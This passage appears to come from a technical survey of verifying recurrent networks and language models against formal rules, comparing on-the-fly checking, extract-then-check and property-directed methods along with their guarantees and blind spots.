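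Mayr and colleagues had planted the violations in the shopping network by adding faulty sequences to its training data. For the rule about the empty cart, the automaton of violations showed that the network accepted a purchase with nothing in the cart whenever a customer had opened a session and looked at the list of products. Finding a violation of a second rule, against buying twice in a row, was harder. At ε = 0.01, it took 81 seconds on average to find the first one, compared with 36 seconds to extract an automaton of the whole network. The fastest run lasted 0.002 seconds, so it probably missed the planted fault.

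### What the logs show about test sets

The log classifier was a language model trained only on normal logs. It accepted a log as normal if it gave the whole sequence a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁷. It accepted none of the 16,800 abnormal test logs. If these were independent draws, then with 95% confidence it accepts fewer than one in 5,600 abnormal logs of that kind. Yet all ten runs of the on-the-fly check found sequences that the classifier accepted even though they contained symbols that appeared only in abnormal logs. The runs found them within six seconds on average.

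Both results can be true because they concern different strings. The test set contained logs from a real file system, whereas the check used sequences that the sampler and L* produced. The automaton of violations accepts sequences in which one of the first two symbols is forbidden, including two-symbol sequences. The fixed threshold probably explains these violations. A sequence's probability is a product with one factor per symbol, so short sequences pass the threshold easily. Even a network that gave all 29 symbols equal probability would accept every sequence of up to four symbols.

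The sampled check therefore exposed a fault that the test set could not, but it did not show that the classifier often misses real anomalies. The fault matters if an attacker can shorten a log or if the software cuts logs into pieces. A second rule shows the limits of a check that finds no violation. Mayr and colleagues had noticed that the symbols 4 and 21 together occur at most five times in many normal logs, and the check found no accepted sequence that exceeded this number. But random sequences rarely contain these two symbols so many times, so few of the 600 strings in the smaller sample would have tested the rule.

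### Spurious violations in the cruise controller

The cruise controller network learned from 200,000 sequences of up to 16 actions. Its rule allows braking only if the driver has accelerated since last braking. On-the-fly checking returned an empty result in every run and took at most 0.63 seconds per run.

Extraction was much slower. At ε = 0.01, four of five runs finished within the 200-second limit, and three of the resulting automata broke the rule. At ε = 0.001, three runs finished and two automata broke it. At ε = 0.0001, no run finished. The network rejected every counterexample found by comparing the automata with the rule. Mayr and colleagues then generated 2 million sequences for each of the five automata that broke the rule, but found no forbidden sequence among them that both the automaton and the network accepted.

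All the extracted automata exceeded the state limit, so they had no PAC guarantee. In 2021, Mayr and colleagues calculated error bounds for such automata that average 7% at ε = 0.01 and 23% at ε = 0.001, and errors that large could easily produce false violations. The experiment shows how extract-then-check misleads when extraction stops early. It doesn't prove that the network obeys the rule, because the 2 million sequences could only confirm violations that the network shared with the automaton, and the on-the-fly samples were much smaller.

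### Blind spots of an empty result

An empty result means only that no string sampled from D violated the property, so the check has the same weaknesses as a sampled equivalence test. It can miss violations that follow a secret prefix, occur in deeply nested strings, or have lengths that D seldom produces. Choosing a better D helps, but using L* does not, because L* needs a violation to learn from.

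The tolerance can also be large compared with the fraction of strings that the network accepts. If the test strings for the parentheses network are uniformly random strings of length 20, only 1.5% of them are balanced. With ε = 0.005, the network can accept unbalanced strings with a probability of 0.5% and still meet the guarantee, so a quarter of the strings it accepts could break the rule. If a network accepts less than 0.5% of strings, it meets the guarantee even when every string it accepts is forbidden.

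The DNA experiment has a related gap. The rule was that the network should accept a sequence of 50 letters only if a certain stretch of six contains more A's and T's than C's and G's. Mayr and colleagues found no violation in random sequences and concluded that the network approximates the property. But the rule forbids only false acceptances, so a network that rejected all the random sequences would also have passed. The experiment does show that on-the-fly checking can finish when extraction does not, because every attempt to extract an automaton from this network ran out of time.

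The same method can compare two networks if the program answers yes whenever they disagree on a string. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on a Tomita grammar and another on a subset of that language. The grammar contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Both networks passed the check that they accept only strings in the grammar. The check for disagreement returned a non-empty automaton, and the second network rejected the empty string.

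### Letting the rule guide the search

*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) combines the two methods. It uses L* to learn the network's language, but compares each hypothesis with the property before drawing any random strings.

1. Compare the hypothesis with P by an exact walk through both automata.
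2. If the hypothesis accepts a forbidden string, run the network on it. If the network accepts it too, stop and report a violation. Otherwise, give the string to L* as a counterexample.
3. If the hypothesis accepts only permitted strings, draw strings from D and look for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects.
4. If there is none, report that the network obeys the rule. Otherwise, give the string to L* and return to step 1.

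The idea comes from black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis developed for finite-state systems. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) describes comparing the hypothesis with the rule as a test of a necessary condition for equivalence, which takes less computation than the random test that follows. A violation found in the hypothesis but not in the network serves as a counterexample that improves the automaton. Unlike on-the-fly checking, the method can find a violation that no random string would reach, if the hypothesis captures enough of the network's structure to suggest it.

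A reported violation is always real, because the network has accepted the string. A pass carries the usual PAC guarantee, because the final hypothesis rejects any violating string that the network accepts. The proof by Khmelnitsky and colleagues covers a single random test, although one run may include many. Their experiments used Angluin's growing sample sizes, which extend the guarantee to runs with many tests.

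They compared the method with two others: testing the rule on random strings, and extracting an automaton and then checking it against the rule. They trained networks on 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over five symbols. Each of the 138 rules permitted every string the original DFA accepts and some others, so a network that matched its DFA perfectly would have obeyed all of its rules. Each run was limited to ten minutes, with ε = δ = 0.0005.

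| | Random testing | Extract-then-check | Property-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules found broken | 122 | 30 | 109 |
| Average time | 92 s | 444 s | 21 s |
| Average length of violating strings | 111 | 7 | 11 |
| Average number of membership queries | 286,063 | 3,701,916 | 28,318 |

Extract-then-check spent its time on automata with 319 states on average, while the property-directed runs ended with 26.

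Random testing found the most violations but had the strictest stopping rule. Its sample size came from Hoeffding's inequality, which is meant for estimating an error rate. At these settings it requires 16.6 million strings, a thousand times as many as Angluin's first test. At the speed in the table, random testing could process about 2 million strings in ten minutes, so it could find a violation or run out of time but never pass a network. Part of the property-directed method's speed advantage therefore comes from its smaller sample.

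The smaller sample also caused some faulty networks to pass. The property-directed method found no violation for 29 rules. Its average time was 21 seconds, so at most four of these runs can have reached the time limit, and at least 25 must have ended with a pass. Random testing found no violation for only 16 rules, so at least nine of the passes were for rules that the network had broken. This is compatible with the guarantee if those violations were rarer than one string in 2,000.

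Hypotheses can also help extend a single violation to longer strings. In one run, the counterexample was `abcee`, and `abce` was a loop in the hypothesis. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop between 1 and 100 times, and the network accepted every resulting string, violating the rule. An automatic version of this procedure found such a family for 81 of the 109 violations. The program runs the network on every string, so these violations are all real. The longest have around 400 symbols, far more than the strings most samplers produce.

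The number of broken rules found also depends on the sampler. In a separate comparison with a five-minute limit, drawing strings from the hypothesis exposed 109 broken rules, drawing random symbols exposed 94, and a search guided by the network's own score exposed 30.

### Robustness as a rule

A robustness check asks whether small changes to an input alter its label. The strings within a given number of symbol replacements of a fixed string form a regular language, so the rule can be regular. Khmelnitsky and colleagues checked neighbourhoods of up to five changes around strings that were mostly between 50 and 500 symbols long. The network passed every check, and the property-directed method took 16 seconds on average, compared with 24 for random testing.

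Their definition calls a network robust if the strings it mislabels within the neighbourhood have a total probability below ε under D, a distribution over all strings. This is far too weak for a long string. A binary string of length 50 has about 2.4 million neighbours within five replacements, and under uniformly random symbols their total probability is at most two in a billion. A network that mislabelled all of them would still satisfy the definition at ε = 0.01. The guarantee is useful only if the test strings come from the neighbourhood, as they did in the random-testing baseline, which made random changes to the original string.

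A check that uses the weights can avoid sampling. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, compute ranges that must contain the network's internal values for every input in a region. These ranges widen as approximation errors accumulate over time steps, so the method splits them at the steps that contribute most to the result. A successful proof covers all inputs in the region, without ε or δ, but it applies to only one small region at a time. The approximation can also be too coarse to prove robustness even where it holds.

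### Rules for language models

A language model generates outputs at random, so a rule about it usually concerns how often it produces a forbidden output. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PCTL, a logic for statements such as "an error occurs within ten steps with probability below 1%". *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (2025) evaluates logical properties, with PAC confidence, of machines that produce an output at every step.

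Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026) propose a form of extract-then-check for language models. A weighted automaton gives each string a number by multiplying the weights along each path for that string and adding up the products, so it can represent a probability distribution over strings. Their test draws outputs from the model and decides, with confidence 1 − δ, whether the model's distribution is within ε of a weighted automaton's. They call a pass a "certificate of abstraction" because it would let users study the automaton in place of the model.

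How much a certificate transfers follows from their measure of distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all strings. Let M be the model's distribution, W the automaton's and S any set of forbidden outputs. The positive and negative differences cancel, so each kind makes up half of the total, and

M(S) ≤ W(S) + ε/2.

If ε is 0.01 and the automaton never produces a forbidden output, the model may still do so in up to 1 of every 200 cases. The certificate would cover every rule at once, whereas sampling the model directly covers only the rules the user checks. But for a single rule, 600 sampled outputs with no violation give the same limit with 95% confidence, without an automaton.

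Obtaining the automaton is the harder part. Agarwal and colleagues' method, which applies to one-layer transformers, fills a table with the model's value for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to θ tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, the table has more than 10^18 entries.
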